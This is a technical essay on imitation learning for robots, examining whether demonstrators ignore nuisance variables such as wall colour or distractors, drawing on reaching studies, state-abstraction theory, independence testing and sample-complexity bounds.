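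A variable's irrelevance in one context therefore doesn't justify leaving it out of the data. Jamshidi and colleagues prove that a learner can be sure of matching the expert's overall results only if it can match them in each context separately. Knowing the context-specific relations can show that imitation is possible where a coarser causal diagram would rule it out. But deciding whether it is possible then becomes NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as a large class of problems with no known efficient general method. Without context-specific relations, a single test on the causal diagram gives the answer.

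Whether the speed limit matters depends on a separate variable, traffic, so a driver can see the traffic and stop looking for signs. The bottle's relevance, however, depends on its own position. One way to handle this is to add to U a variable that records whether the path is clear. The bottle's label, colour and exact position on the far side of the table can then stay in V, and the equation holds in every scene. But the expert still has to look at the bottle to find out whether it can be ignored.

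This can make tests of reliance misleading. Zhang and colleagues' method blurs randomly chosen patches of the image and records how much the predicted action changes. If the blur hides the bottle, even an ideal policy may slow down or swing wide, because the image no longer shows whether the path is clear. The method would count this change as reliance on a nuisance.

*A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies* (Gao, Belkhale and colleagues, 2025) avoids part of the problem by classifying changes to a task rather than objects. A change is "behavioural" if it alters the expert policy's distribution over actions. The paper lists distractor placement among the changes that don't affect behaviour and clutter among those that do. Moving a bottle ten centimetres could be either kind, and the definition classifies it correctly as long as someone knows what the expert would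 do. A benchmark that scatters distractors at random will mix the two kinds of change. If the success rate then falls, the result doesn't show whether the robot was distracted by objects it should have ignored or failed to steer around objects in its way.

### Irrelevance under one instruction

Some objects are relevant only because an instruction refers to them. In one example, Gao and colleagues change "pick up carrot" to "pick up object in sink". The robot makes the same movement in both cases, but under the second instruction it needs to see the sink to know which object to lift. Another example is "hand me something I can use to clean up this mess". The robot doesn't touch the mess, but it needs to see it to know whether to hand over a cloth or a dustpan.

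The meaning of even a simple phrase like "the cup" can depend on nearby objects. Suppose someone says "fill the cup" when there are two identical cups, one next to a teapot and the other upside down on a drying rack. Most people would choose the one by the teapot. The teapot and the rack are both relevant because they help to identify the cup, even though a robot filling it from a jug would handle neither.

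The division into U and V therefore has to carry the instruction with it. For each instruction l there is a set of relevant variables U_l and a remainder V_l, and the assumption becomes

π*(a | U_l, V_l, l) = π*(a | U_l, l).

Zhang and colleagues' criterion of physical interaction misses objects that serve only as landmarks. A policy that has to follow many instructions may be able to discard very little before reading the instruction. For example, wall colour, the standard example of a nuisance, is relevant to "put the cup by the blue wall".

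Parts of the instruction can also be irrelevant for a time. In *State Abstraction Discovery from Irrelevant State Variables*, Jong and Stone (2005) studied a simulated taxi on a five-by-five grid. The taxi has to fetch a passenger from one of four landmarks and drive to another. The destination doesn't affect where the taxi should go until the passenger is on board. Their program discovered this by comparing the results of 25 separate training runs, and expressed it as a rule.

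From a sample of 20 trips, it also inferred the faulty rule that a taxi's north–south position is irrelevant when the taxi is in the rightmost column and carrying a passenger. The rule usually holds, because going left is usually best there, but it fails when the passenger wants to go to the landmark in the top right corner. A learner has to infer the boundary of a context, and can get it wrong when the sample is small.

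*Diagnosing Compositional Generalization in Sequential Robot Tasks* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which a later part of the instruction is relevant to an earlier step. The robot has to place one object in a container and then a second object in a different container. The instruction names both objects and the second container, but not the first container. The name of the second container matters during the first placement, even though it might seem useful only later, because it rules out one of the places where the robot could put the first object.

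Wang and colleagues compared a policy that received the whole instruction with one that received only the part for the current stage. A tracking program chose that part using the objects' true positions, so mistakes about the stage don't explain the result. During the first placement, the stage-by-stage policy was told which object to move but not which container to avoid. More training data can't fix this, because a policy's actions cannot depend on information it never receives. Suppose the forbidden container is equally likely to be any of the four, and the expert chooses evenly among the other three. A policy that imitates the expert as closely as possible without this information will choose evenly among all four, so it will use the forbidden one a quarter of the time.

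On new combinations of objects and containers, the policy with the whole instruction broke the rule substantially less often, but it too needed suitable training data. In a version with 36 possible tasks, Wang and colleagues always trained it on 12, but varied how many pairings of first object and second container those 12 covered. With fewer pairings, the robot more often put the first object in the forbidden container in new combinations.

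Hiding the inactive parts of an instruction can still be useful when they do not affect the current stage. In another task, the robot places an object in a container and then presses a button of a given colour. The button does not affect the placement, and the stage-by-stage policy did well on new combinations even with sparse training data. To simplify a robot's input this way, a designer has to know in advance which stages constrain one another.

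### The optimal action and the expert's action

Irrelevance can also be defined by what a task requires, without reference to any particular expert. Jong and Stone do this with a notion they call policy irrelevance. Let Q*(s, a) be the total reward expected from taking action a in state s and acting optimally from then on. Describe each state by two groups of variables, X and Y. Then Y is policy irrelevant at s if some single action is optimal in every state that has the same X as s:

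∃a ∀s′ ∀a′: Q*(s′, a) ≥ Q*(s′, a′),

where s′ ranges over the states that agree with s on X. If this holds at every s, an agent can behave optimally without ever looking at Y.

The definition requires only that *some* optimal policy ignores Y. Other optimal policies may still depend on it, as when the handle and the rim were equally good grips. Jong and Stone's smallest example makes this precise. It has two actions, here called p and q, and when X = 1, Y determines whether the agent is in a good state or a poor one.

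| State | Action p | Action q |
|---|---|---|
| X = 0, either value of Y | Pays 0, leads to the good state | Pays 1, leads to the poor state |
| X = 1, good state | Pays 3, ends the episode | Pays 3, ends the episode |
| X = 1, poor state | Pays 0, ends the episode | Pays 1, ends the episode |

The policy that takes p when X = 0 and q when X = 1 is optimal and never uses Y, so Y is policy irrelevant. A second policy is also optimal but depends on Y, because it takes p in the good state and q in the poor one.

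An agent that learns by trial and error needs Y to learn how to act well, even though it can act well without Y once it has learned. If it merges the good and poor states because Y is policy-irrelevant, then when X = 0, action q appears to lead to the same state as p while giving 1 more reward. The agent therefore chooses q and ends up with a total reward of 2 instead of 3.

*Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs* (Li, Walsh and Littman, 2006) gives a general treatment of such merging. Walsh, Li and Littman later summarised the theory in *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*. An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the standard mathematical model of a task with states, actions and rewards, and an abstraction is a rule for treating different states as one. The theory distinguishes five types of abstraction by what each preserves. Of the two strictest, one preserves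 the rewards and transitions of every action, and the other preserves the value of every action under every policy. The other three appear below, with the variables each keeps in a small example world.

| What the abstraction preserves | Variables it keeps | Is the best plan in the simplified world always optimal in the real one? |
|---|---|---|
| The optimal value of every action | Both coordinates and colour | Yes |
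| The optimal action and its value | Both coordinates | Yes |
| The optimal action only | One coordinate | No |

The agent in this world moves around a grid and can also change a colour and a counter, neither of which helps it reach the goal. Changing the colour carries a larger penalty at some colours than at others. Colour therefore affects the value of an action that no sensible agent would take, so it is relevant only if the values of bad actions matter. Policy irrelevance, which Walsh and colleagues place in the bottom row, is the only one of the five types without a guarantee for planning.

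Hiding a policy-irrelevant variable can make a behaviour-cloned policy worse than the optimal expert it copies. Behaviour cloning doesn't estimate values, so it avoids the mistake of the agent that merged the two states, but it can still choose the wrong actions. Suppose the expert follows the second optimal policy in Jong and Stone's example, and episodes start equally often in each of the four states. Both starts with X = 0 lead to the good state, so three quarters of the expert's decisions at X = 1 take place there, and the expert chooses p. The other quarter take place in the poor state, where the expert chooses q. A learner that can't observe Y will copy the overall frequencies and choose p 75% of the time in both states. In the poor state it will earn 0.25 on average, compared with the expert's 1.

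One expert's behaviour is also a poor guide to what the task requires. When Jong and Stone trained an agent on this example for 50 episodes, it valued the two actions in the good state at 3.00 and 2.60, although both are worth exactly 3. Anyone studying that agent would conclude that it needed Y. Over 25 separate training runs, a statistical test did not reject the hypothesis that Y is irrelevant, but firmly rejected the same hypothesis for X. Robot demonstrations often come from only a few people, and any habits they share would look like requirements of the task.

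Policy irrelevance also cannot be checked one variable at a time. Jong and Stone note that if a relevant variable is duplicated, each copy is policy irrelevant given the other, but the pair is not. For example, a robot with two cameras that both show the cup may work with either one covered but fail with both covered, so covering them one at a time would not reveal that the robot needs at least one.

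An expert can also ignore something that the optimal action depends on. Suppose a demonstrator is told to put the cup on the counter and never notices a small lamp which shows that part of the counter is hot. The lamp doesn't influence the demonstrator's actions, so it is a nuisance relative to this expert and the equation holds. An optimal expert would look at the lamp, so it is relevant if we judge by the optimal action, as Zhang and colleagues do. A learned policy would be right to use the lamp to avoid the hot area, even though the demonstrator ignored it. The policy might have learned what such lamps mean from training on images and text.

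## Whether human demonstrators meet the assumption

The demonstrator who overlooked the lamp used less of the scene than the task required. The assumption about experts fails in the opposite case, when a demonstrator responds to things that are irrelevant to the task. Psychologists have studied this for decades by recording people's hands as they reach for one object with others nearby, and have repeatedly found that the other objects change the movement. But an object that could get in the hand's way is relevant, so for each experiment we first need to know whether the extra object was a possible obstacle.

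### Objects near the hand's path

Chapman and Goodale (2008), in *Missing in action*, asked 13 right-handed adults to reach as quickly as possible from a button to a strip of tape about 45 cm away. On most trials, two boxes, each 25 cm tall, stood on the table, one on each side of the midline. Participants had to pass the hand between the boxes but otherwise ignore the boxes' positions. In the two most informative arrangements, one box was 10 cm from the midline and the other 15 cm, so the gap was off-centre to the left or right. The table shows the distance between the hand's average paths in these two arrangements, 25 cm into the reach.

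| Distance of the boxes from the button | Sideways difference between the paths |
|---|---|
| 9 cm | 40 mm |
| 24 cm | 34 mm |
| 44 cm, level with the strip | 20 mm |
| 64 cm, beyond the strip | 3 mm |

Boxes that the hand had to pass moved its path by up to 4 cm. Boxes beyond the strip were just as easy to see, but the path differed by only 3 mm, which could be due to chance. This fits the assumption well, so long as the relevant variables include obstacles, even those the hand would probably not hit. A hand moving straight ahead would probably have cleared every one of these boxes. Chapman and Goodale call the avoidance system "extremely sensitive and conservative". A bottle 10 cm to the side of a robot's path may therefore affect how a person steers the robot, even though an engineer would class it as a distractor.

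In a second experiment, with 20 people, some of the boxes were only 2 cm tall. Short boxes caused less deviation than tall ones when they were halfway along the reach, where the hand is well above the table. Short and tall boxes had similar effects when they were level with the strip, where the hand comes down. Again, the size of the response depended on how much the box was in the way.

In the first experiment, however, the hand's top speed was about 3% lower when the boxes beyond the strip were 10 cm from the midline rather than 15 cm, even though a hand would have had to overshoot the strip by about 14 cm to touch them. If this effect is real, it is a small violation of the assumption that affects the hand's speed more than its path.

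The participants kept their eyes on a fixed point throughout, so they were adjusting their reaches to boxes they weren't looking at. Chapman and Goodale also describe earlier research on a patient with extinction, a disorder in which people fail to notice one of two objects that appear together. The patient's reaches avoided obstacles the patient was unaware of. Eye tracking and interviews may therefore miss some of what affects a demonstrator's movements.

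### Avoidance or distraction

People may also veer because they start to plan a reach towards the wrong object, and traces of that plan remain in the actual movement. James Tresilian, a movement scientist, distinguished this kind of distraction from avoidance in a 1999 letter. Avoidance is a planned response to an object, whereas distraction is a failure to select the target completely. An expert who avoids obstacles can satisfy the assumption, but one who gets distracted does not.

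Some of the evidence usually cited for distraction also fits avoidance. According to Castiello's *Grasping a fruit* (1996), Tipper, Lortie and Baylis found in 1992 that a distractor interfered significantly with a reach only if it was on or near the hand's path. Tresilian's experiments favour avoidance. As Chapman and Goodale explain, he kept the target and the other object in place and changed only the posture of the participant's wrist. The other object disturbed the grasp when it was in the way of the fingers, but not when the new posture kept them clear of it. If distraction were the cause, the object should have disturbed the grasp equally in both postures.

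The results of Tipper, Howard and Jackson's 1997 experiments, summarised in *Attentional coding* (1998), are harder to explain as avoidance. When the distractor was close to the reaching hand and the target was far away on the other side, the path bent away from the distractor. But when the target was near and the distractor far, the middle of the path tended to shift towards the distractor, which is the opposite of avoiding it. Tipper and colleagues concluded that both objects can trigger reaches, which then compete.

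*The attractiveness of salient distractors to reaching movements is task dependent* explains how such competition could bend a path in either direction. The hand sets off towards the distractor if the person starts to move before the competition is over, and slightly away from it if the person has already suppressed the competing plan. Averages can hide this effect. If a distractor pulled half of all reaches 10 mm closer and pushed the other half 10 mm away, it would change every reach but leave the average path the same.

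The best way to rule out collision avoidance is to use something the hand can't hit. Howard and Tipper used a small light set flush with the table, and people veered away from it as they reached for a target. Tresilian objected that the experimenters had told people to attend to the light, and that people veered only when the arm could have blocked their view of it. He thought they were veering to keep the light in sight. Castiello (1999), in *Reply to Tresilian*, answered that people needed to see only the light's colour and could ignore it once they began to reach. He also pointed out that the eyes veer away from irrelevant stimuli too, although they can't collide with anything.

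On Tresilian's account, the instruction made the light relevant, so the experiment does not count against the assumption. On Castiello's account, the light was no longer relevant by the time people moved, and they still veered. The experiment doesn't show which account is right. Either way, a demonstrator told only to pick up the red cup has less reason to attend to a light than Howard and Tipper's participants had.

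An instruction can also make people disregard an object. In *Online updating of obstacle positions when intercepting a virtual target*, people slid a finger across a screen to hit a moving target, passing through a gap between two circles. When they had to treat the circles as obstacles and the gap changed size during the movement, they adjusted their response to the target accordingly. When the experimenters told them that the same circles were irrelevant, changing the gap had no effect.

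Even when an object is in the way, features other than its position and size may affect how people move around it. *The Effect of Similarity* reports that non-spatial features, including colour, influence how people avoid an obstacle. If this also holds for people demonstrating tasks to robots, a bottle's colour may affect how widely they steer around it. Colour would then be a relevant variable, along with whether the bottle is in the way.

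### Traces of earlier movements

Objects that are no longer there can also affect a reach. Jax and Rosenbaum (2007), in *Hand Path Priming in Manual Obstacle Avoidance*, had students slide a wooden dowel across a table to steer a stick-figure arm on a screen from a central circle to one of 12 targets around it. For one group of 17 students, an obstacle appeared halfway to the target on about half of the trials. On trials without an obstacle, their paths curved more if the previous trial had one. The paths straightened with each further trial without an obstacle, but even after three such trials, the hand set off less directly than in a second group, who never met an obstacle.

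To test whether the students had been guessing what would come next, Jax and Rosenbaum gave 34 other students a fixed sequence, with two obstacle trials followed by two clear ones, and told half of them the sequence. The carry-over was no weaker in either group. Jax and Rosenbaum suggest that people reuse their last plan and edit it incompletely, because making an unnecessary curve takes less effort than making a new plan.

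This experiment shows that the current scene doesn't fully account for people's actions, but not that people respond to nuisance variables, because the earlier obstacle is not part of the current scene. Carry-over from earlier trials only adds noise to the demonstrations if the nuisance variables are unrelated to what happened on those trials. If they are related, carry-over can make an irrelevant variable predict the action. Suppose a reach curves 5 mm more whenever it follows a detour, and a demonstrator records in two rooms. Half of the clear reaches follow a detour in the room with a white wall, and none do in the room with a grey wall. Clear reaches will then curve 2.5 mm more on average in front of the white wall, even if the demonstrator never looks at either wall.

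A bottle at the edge of the table can be a similar clue. If the demonstrator has just moved it there from the middle, it is no longer in the way, but its new position suggests that the last reach was a detour.

### Circles that cannot get in the way

The best-measured effect of irrelevant surroundings is the Ebbinghaus illusion, in which a disc looks smaller when surrounded by large circles and larger when surrounded by small ones. Aglioti, DeSouza and Goodale tested in 1995 whether the illusion also affects how people pick up the disc. When people reach for an object, their thumb and finger open wider than the object and then close on it, and the widest opening depends on the object's size. The researchers concluded that the circles affected people's judgements of size but not the widest opening, and argued that separate visual systems control perception and action.

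The data were less clear-cut than the conclusion. *How prism adaptation reveals the distinct use of size and positions* points out that the illusion's effect on grip in that experiment was about 65% of its effect on judgements. The design may explain the difference. People judged two discs side by side but grasped only one at a time, and comparing two discs directly increases the illusion by about 50%. If grip followed perceived size exactly, it would therefore show about two thirds of the effect on judgements, close to the 65% observed.

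Across six studies from 1995 to 2003, including the original, the circles changed the grip by between 0.95 and 1.6 mm. Defenders of the two-systems theory proposed that people were avoiding the circles as if they were obstacles. In the usual display, the small circles are close to the disc and the large ones are further away, so people might open their fingers wide enough to clear the small circles but fit them inside the ring of large ones. Two experiments on this idea, published in 2001 and 2003, produced opposite results.

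Kopiske, Bruno and colleagues (2016), in *The functional subdivision of the visual brain*, set out to resolve the conflict. They tested 144 people, 36 in each of four laboratories, after a journal had reviewed and accepted their design. The participants picked up plastic discs, 28 to 32 mm wide, from sheets of paper with circles printed on them. Kopiske and colleagues varied the size of the circles and their distance from the disc separately:

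| Circles | Gap between circles and disc | Average widest grip |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 3–5 mm | 69.1 mm |
| Small | 11–13 mm | 68.5 mm |
| Large | 3–5 mm | 68.0 mm |
| Large | 11–13 mm | 68.0 mm |

Obstacle avoidance predicts a wider grip for large, close circles than for small, distant ones. The illusion predicts a narrower grip, and the measured grip was narrower by half a millimetre (p = 0.008). The traditional comparison, between the first and last rows, gave a difference of 1.15 mm. Making the disc 4 mm wider increased the grip by 3.7 mm, so changing the circles had about the same effect as making the disc 1.25 mm wider.

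Researchers still disagree about whether perception and action use separate visual systems. *Looking at the Ebbinghaus illusion*, for example, defends a difference between the two. Whichever side is right, the grip changes with the printed circles, even though they can't obstruct the hand and have no bearing on the task. This violates exclusion, but only slightly, since the grip changes by less than 2% and the disc remains just as easy to grasp.

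The Ebbinghaus illusion's effect on grip also doesn't generalise to all misleading surroundings. In *Why some size illusions affect grip aperture*, Smeets, Kleijn and colleagues (2020) used a different illusion that changed people's judgements of size by about 10% but had no effect on their grasps. They suggest that the Ebbinghaus illusion is unusual because it also alters where an object's edges appear to be. So a dotted mat under the red cup might change a person's grip slightly, while many other patterns would not.

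### What people leave out of a plan

Evidence on planning is more favourable to the assumption. Ho, Abel and colleagues (2022), in *People Construct Simplified Mental Representations to Plan*, propose that people plan with a reduced picture of a scene that contains only some of its obstacles. In their model, the value of a reduced picture is the quality of the plan it produces, tested in the full scene, minus a penalty for each obstacle it includes. Leaving out a wall in a far corner of a maze avoids that penalty and makes the route no worse, whereas leaving out a wall across the shortest route produces a plan that runs into it.

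They tested the model by having people plan routes through mazes on a screen and then asking them how aware they had been of each obstacle. People reported more awareness of the obstacles that the model included, and in other versions of the experiment they remembered those obstacles better. This suggests that people make a similar division between relevant and nuisance variables on their own, and count obstacles in their way as relevant.

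However, an object that a person leaves out of their plan may still affect their movement. The participants in the mazes chose routes on a grid, so their paths couldn't bend by a few millimetres. In the patient with extinction, an object affected the hand even though the patient was not aware of it. The assumption is therefore safer for a demonstrator's coarse choices, such as which cup to lift and which side of the bottle to pass, than for the exact path of the hand.

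Research on eye movements supports a similar conclusion. *Where Do Humans Look When Demonstrating to Robots?* (Ishida, Matsubara and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier studies of people doing everyday tasks with their own hands. People look mostly at things the task requires, not at whatever is most conspicuous. About a third of their fixations on objects serve to locate the next object, direct the hand, align one object with another or check an object's state. This is good evidence that practised people seek little information from the wall. But a fixation shows only where someone looked, not what information they got by looking there, and Chapman and Goodale's participants responded to boxes they never looked at directly.

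### Working through a robot

People have less practice steering a robot arm than reaching with their own hands. Ishida and colleagues tested whether the equipment changes where demonstrators look. Eight people moved a fork or a spoon to a cup or a knife rest in four ways: with their bare hands, with a handheld robot gripper, with a robot arm that they moved directly, and with a leader–follower system, in which the person moves one arm and a second arm, some distance away, copies it. Another eight used their own hands but saw the scene through a headset in two of their three conditions.

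For each attempt, Ishida and colleagues measured whether the person's gaze was closer on average to the task object or to the hand or gripper. Gaze was closer to the object significantly less often with the leader–follower system than with bare hands, probably because people can feel where their own hand is but have to watch a remote gripper. People also looked more at the hand when a headset showed the scene from above than when it showed the scene from their own viewpoint. Asking people to look at the task objects moved their gaze back towards the objects, but it also increased reported workload in the headset group.

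None of this contradicts the assumption, because the gripper and the task objects are both relevant variables. The measure compares gaze at one with gaze at the other, and cannot detect glances at the background. The study shows that the equipment changes which relevant variables people monitor most closely. The equipment may also give people reasons to use things an engineer would call nuisances. A leader–follower system delays the motion, removes the sense of touch and puts the person further from the gripper. To judge how far the gripper is above the table, an operator might watch its shadow, or its reflection in something shiny. Zhang and colleagues list lighting reflections among the nuisances, but this operator would find the reflection useful.

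The change in gaze affected how well a learned policy worked. Ishida and colleagues trained policies on leader–follower demonstrations, altering the parts of each image far from where they predicted a person would look. When they based these predictions on the bare-handed recordings, the robot picked up the fork in 11 of 16 trials with distractors on the table. When they used the leader–follower recordings instead, it failed in all 16. A policy trained without gaze data succeeded in three. One possible reason is that the robot already has its gripper's position from its joint readings, so gaze at the gripper adds little. Another is that gaze divided between several things is harder to predict. A demonstrator's gaze is therefore an unreliable guide to the variables a policy needs unless researchers account for the equipment.

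Handheld grippers, which people used to record Xiaomi's 100,000 hours of data, may be less of a problem. In Ishida and colleagues' small sample, only the leader–follower system differed significantly from bare hands.

### Differences between demonstrators

The demonstrators in a large dataset don't all move alike. In Kopiske and colleagues' experiment, the reported standard errors imply that people's average grips varied with a standard deviation of about 11 mm, roughly ten times the effect of the circles. Some of this variation may come from how the markers sat on different fingers. Movement times also varied widely. People used different strategies even in Chapman and Goodale's simple task, where three of 20 sometimes went around the outside of the boxes when they weren't told to go between them.

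Differences between demonstrators matter when the background reveals who made the recording. Suppose one demonstrator grips a red cup by the handle 90% of the time and another does so 10% of the time. They make equal numbers of recordings, each in a room with a different wall colour. Across the whole dataset, someone who sees only the cup can predict the grip no better than chance, but someone who also sees the wall colour can predict it correctly 90% of the time.

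Each demonstrator satisfies the assumption, since neither would change grip if someone repainted the wall. The pooled data violate it because the two demonstrators grip the cup differently and were recorded in different rooms. The wall therefore indicates who is demonstrating, which the images don't otherwise show, so the grip depends on the wall even given the cup, the arm and the instruction. Recording both demonstrators in both rooms would remove this dependence, while more recordings of each demonstrator in their original room would only make the dependence easier to learn.

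### Scripted experts

Much research on robot policies uses no human demonstrators. Zhang and colleagues, for example, trained their policy on 3,600 demonstrations from a benchmark built on RLBench, a robot simulator. James, Ma and colleagues, who developed RLBench, explain that it produces demonstrations with a motion planner, a program that calculates how an arm can get from one position to another. A task's designer attaches a series of waypoints to its objects, such as a point just above the lid of a jar. The planner reads the objects' exact positions from the simulator and moves the arm through the waypoints in order.

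The planner never receives an image, so wall colour, lighting and table texture cannot affect its actions. Exclusion holds by construction for these variables, and no experiment is needed to confirm it.

Obstacles are the exception. The planner first tries a straight path to the next waypoint and checks it for collisions, unless the task's designer has switched this check off. If something is in the way, the planner searches at random for a detour. A distractor therefore affects the demonstration only if it blocks the straight path, however close it is. A person would probably leave more room, as Chapman and Goodale's participants did, so the line between relevant and irrelevant objects is much sharper in scripted data than in human data.

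Sufficiency is less certain, because the planner knows where every object is, including objects the cameras can't see. If a box hides the cup from every camera, the arm still goes straight to the cup, and nothing in the images explains why. Any background feature that happens to correlate with the cup's position will then help predict the movement. The simulator can also discard failed attempts and try again. This is a form of selection, although wall colour can't make a planner fail.

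Zhang and colleagues' benchmark is therefore a favourable setting for their assumption. If a policy trained on this data responds to the wall, an engineer can be confident that it did not copy the response from the expert. In a policy trained on human data, the same response could come from the learning process, a demonstrator's habit or a mixture of demonstrators in different rooms.

### Why recordings are weak evidence

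*The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure* (Shah and Peters, 2020) proves that no test for conditional independence works well in general, so an engineer cannot rely on such a test alone to check whether recordings of human demonstrators meet the assumption. If the variables are continuous and a test has a false-alarm rate of at most 5% for every distribution in which the independence holds, it will detect any given dependence at most 5% of the time. This is no better than ignoring the data and raising an alarm at random 5% of the time.

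No two recordings have exactly the same cup position. To learn whether the window matters at a given position, a test has to compare recordings with slightly different positions and assume that the slight difference doesn't explain the different actions. If the expert's action could change arbitrarily sharply with the cup's position, the difference in position could always be the explanation.

Practical tests get around this by assuming that the relationships are simple enough to estimate. Shah and Peters' own test first predicts the action A from U, and separately predicts the nuisance variable V from U. For each recording i it multiplies the two errors:

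R_i = (A_i − f(U_i)) × (V_i − g(U_i)),

where f and g are the two fitted predictors. If A is conditionally independent of V and both predictors are good, these products average out to about zero. The test statistic is √n times the average of the R_i, divided by their standard deviation, where n is the number of recordings. Values beyond about ±2 suggest a dependence.

For robot data, f has to predict the expert's action from the relevant variables, which is the same problem the learner is trying to solve. If f is slightly wrong for cups on the left, and the window is usually bright when the cup is on the left, g must capture that relationship accurately, or the test may wrongly indicate that the action depends on the window. The test can also miss a real dependence, because the errors can cancel if a distractor pulls some reaches towards it and pushes others away.

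Even a perfect test of the recordings could be wrong about what a demonstrator relies on, as the examples of the cup's reflection and the two separate rooms showed. A more direct test is to change only the nuisance and see whether the demonstrator's actions change.

### A paired-scene test

In this design, the demonstrator does the same task twice, with the robot, the cup and every possible obstacle in the same positions, but with a different wall colour or a different object in the far corner. The experimenter chooses at random which version comes first, then repeats the procedure with new cup positions. Because U is the same within each pair, the experimenter does not have to model how the action depends on U.

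The two movements will not be identical, since people vary from one attempt to the next. As soon as the arm has moved slightly differently, the relevant variables differ too. This doesn't spoil the comparison, provided that it covers whole movements. Write U_t and a_t for the relevant variables and the action at step t. If the assumption holds and the nuisance v has no physical effect on the arm or the cup, then the probability of a whole movement from a given starting point is

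p(movement | v) = ∏_t π*(a_t | U_t, L) × p(U_{t+1} | U_t, a_t),

with one factor of each kind for every step. The nuisance v does not appear on the right-hand side, so movements in the two versions of a scene should have the same distribution from start to finish.

The random order also provides the basis for a statistical test. If the wall has no effect, each difference within a pair was equally likely to have the opposite sign. With ten pairs, the chance that all ten differences have the same sign is 2 in 1,024, or about 0.2%. In general, the experimenter can flip the signs at random many times and count how often the average difference is at least as large as the one observed. The test needs no assumption about how smoothly people's actions change with the position of the cup.

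Chapman and Goodale's procedure is a good model for running the trials. Their participants wore goggles that stayed opaque while the experimenter arranged the boxes, so they did not see what had changed. The arrangements also came in a shuffled order, which is important because of the carry-over that Jax and Rosenbaum found. If every plain wall followed a trial with an obstacle, reaches in front of plain walls would be more curved whatever the wall looked like. A few neutral trials between the two members of a pair would reduce the carry-over further.

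When demonstrators see the scene on a screen or through a headset, recolouring the wall in the video is an even cleaner method. Repainting a real wall slightly changes the light that falls on the cup, but an edited video can leave the cup's pixels exactly as they were.

Some scenes should include an object with an obvious effect, such as a bottle directly in the arm's path. If the bottle doesn't change the recorded movements, the measurements are too coarse to show whether the wall does. For objects near the path, the experimenter also has to distinguish avoidance from distraction, and could do this by including things that cannot obstruct the arm, an idea borrowed from Kopiske and colleagues. A demonstrator who steers around a real bottle, but not around a life-size photograph of it lying flat on the table, is probably avoiding a collision, while one who veers away from both is responding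 to the bottle's appearance.

The smaller the effect that matters, the more pairs the test needs. Suppose the sideways position of a demonstrator's hand, halfway through a reach, varies between attempts with a standard deviation of 10 mm. The difference between two attempts then has a standard deviation of about 14 mm. The test needs about 63 pairs for an 80% chance of detecting a 5 mm shift at the usual 5% significance level, and about 390 pairs for a 2 mm shift. A handful of pairs would be enough to detect a 40 mm shift like the largest that Chapman and Goodale found.

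Failing to detect a difference does not show that there is none. The experimenter should decide in advance how large a shift would be harmless, for instance because the gripper tolerates it, and then check whether the plausible range for the true shift lies within that limit. With 390 pairs and an observed average of zero, the range would extend about 1.4 mm either side of zero. Kopiske and colleagues addressed the same problem with Bayes factors, which compare how probable the data are under two hypotheses and can therefore favour the hypothesis of no effect.

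An average path can hide a dependence, so the experimenter should also compare how often the demonstrator chooses the handle or the rim, and how much the movements vary. A more general check is to train a program to predict from the recorded movement alone which version of the scene the demonstrator saw, then test it on pairs left out of training. If the assumption holds, the predictions should be right about half the time. Analysing each demonstrator separately also helps, because one who veers left and another who veers right would look unaffected when their data are combined.

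The result applies only to the changes the experimenter tried. A demonstrator who ignores wall colours may still respond to a person walking past, so the experimenter should choose changes that reflect the places where the robot will work. The test should also use the same equipment as data collection, since someone who ignores shadows when reaching by hand may depend on them when steering a distant gripper.

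## What the assumption guarantees for a cloned policy

Even if a demonstrator passes every test of this kind, so that the equation for π* holds exactly for them, the policy the robot learns from the recordings may still depend on V. Whether this happens depends largely on which scenes the recordings contain and how well the robot can perceive U. The assumption's most straightforward benefit is that it leaves a learner far fewer rules to consider.

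### Fewer candidate rules

Suppose 20 yes-or-no variables describe each scene, such as whether the cup is on the left and whether the blind is open. The expert either closes the gripper or waits, and always does the same thing in the same scene. If any variable might matter, writing down the expert's rule takes one bit for each of the 2^20 possible scenes, or 1,048,576 bits.

If only four of the variables matter, the rule needs one answer for each of their 16 combinations, which takes 16 bits. Identifying those four takes about 12 more bits, because there are 4,845 ways to choose four variables from 20. The total is about 28 bits.

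A standard result in learning theory converts this count into a number of examples. Let H be a finite set of candidate rules that includes the expert's, and suppose the learner picks any rule in H that agrees with all m of its examples. A rule that is wrong in more than a fraction ε of scenes agrees with one random example with probability less than 1 − ε. It agrees with m independent examples with probability less than (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). The chance that any such bad rule survives is therefore at most |H| e^(−εm). To keep this below δ, it is enough that

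m ≥ (1/ε)(ln |H| + ln(1/δ)),

which is the form given in *occams razor and pac learning* (2014). For an error of 1% and a confidence of 95%, ε is 0.01 and ln(1/δ) is about 3.

| What the learner knows in advance | Bits to specify the rule | Natural log of the number of rules | Examples that suffice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1,048,576 | 726,817 | About 73 million |
| Only four variables matter | 28.2 | 19.6 | About 2,260 |
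| Which four variables matter | 16 | 11.1 | About 1,410 |

Most of the reduction in the bound comes from knowing that few variables matter, even without knowing which. Adding nuisance variables raises the bound only a little, to about 3,850 when four of 1,000 variables matter.

These numbers of examples are sufficient but not necessary. If all scenes were equally common, a learner that memorised every scene it met and guessed in the rest would reach an average error of 1% after about 4.1 million examples. That is well below 73 million, but about 1,800 times as many as the four-variable learner needs.

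Finding the right rule can take a lot of computation even when there are enough examples to identify it. The obvious method tries every set of four variables: 4,845 sets for 20 variables and about 41 billion for 1,000. In general, the work grows roughly as n^k, where n is the number of variables and k is the number that matter. *Learning functions of k relevant variables* (Mossel, O'Donnell and Servedio, 2004) cuts the exponent by about 30% for examples drawn uniformly at random.

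More importantly, H is the learner's set of candidate rules. If a network can represent every rule on 20 variables, H includes all of them, even if the expert uses only four variables. The network may tend to learn simple rules, but the bound doesn't account for this. The bound becomes tighter only if someone builds the assumption into the learner.

The bound also assumes independent examples, and successive frames of one reach are nearly identical. Foster and colleagues get around this by counting whole demonstrations. Suppose the expert is deterministic, there are |Π| candidate policies, and the total reward for a task lies between 0 and R. They prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, a policy cloned with the log loss falls short of the expert's average reward by at most

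8R ln(2|Π|/δ) / n,

where n is the number of demonstrations. If success counts as 1 and the same rule applies at every step, about 18,600 demonstrations are enough to lose no more than one percentage point of success in the four-variable example. Without the assumption, the figure is about 580 million. The length of the task doesn't appear in the formula, and the bound already allows for mistakes that lead the robot into further mistakes.

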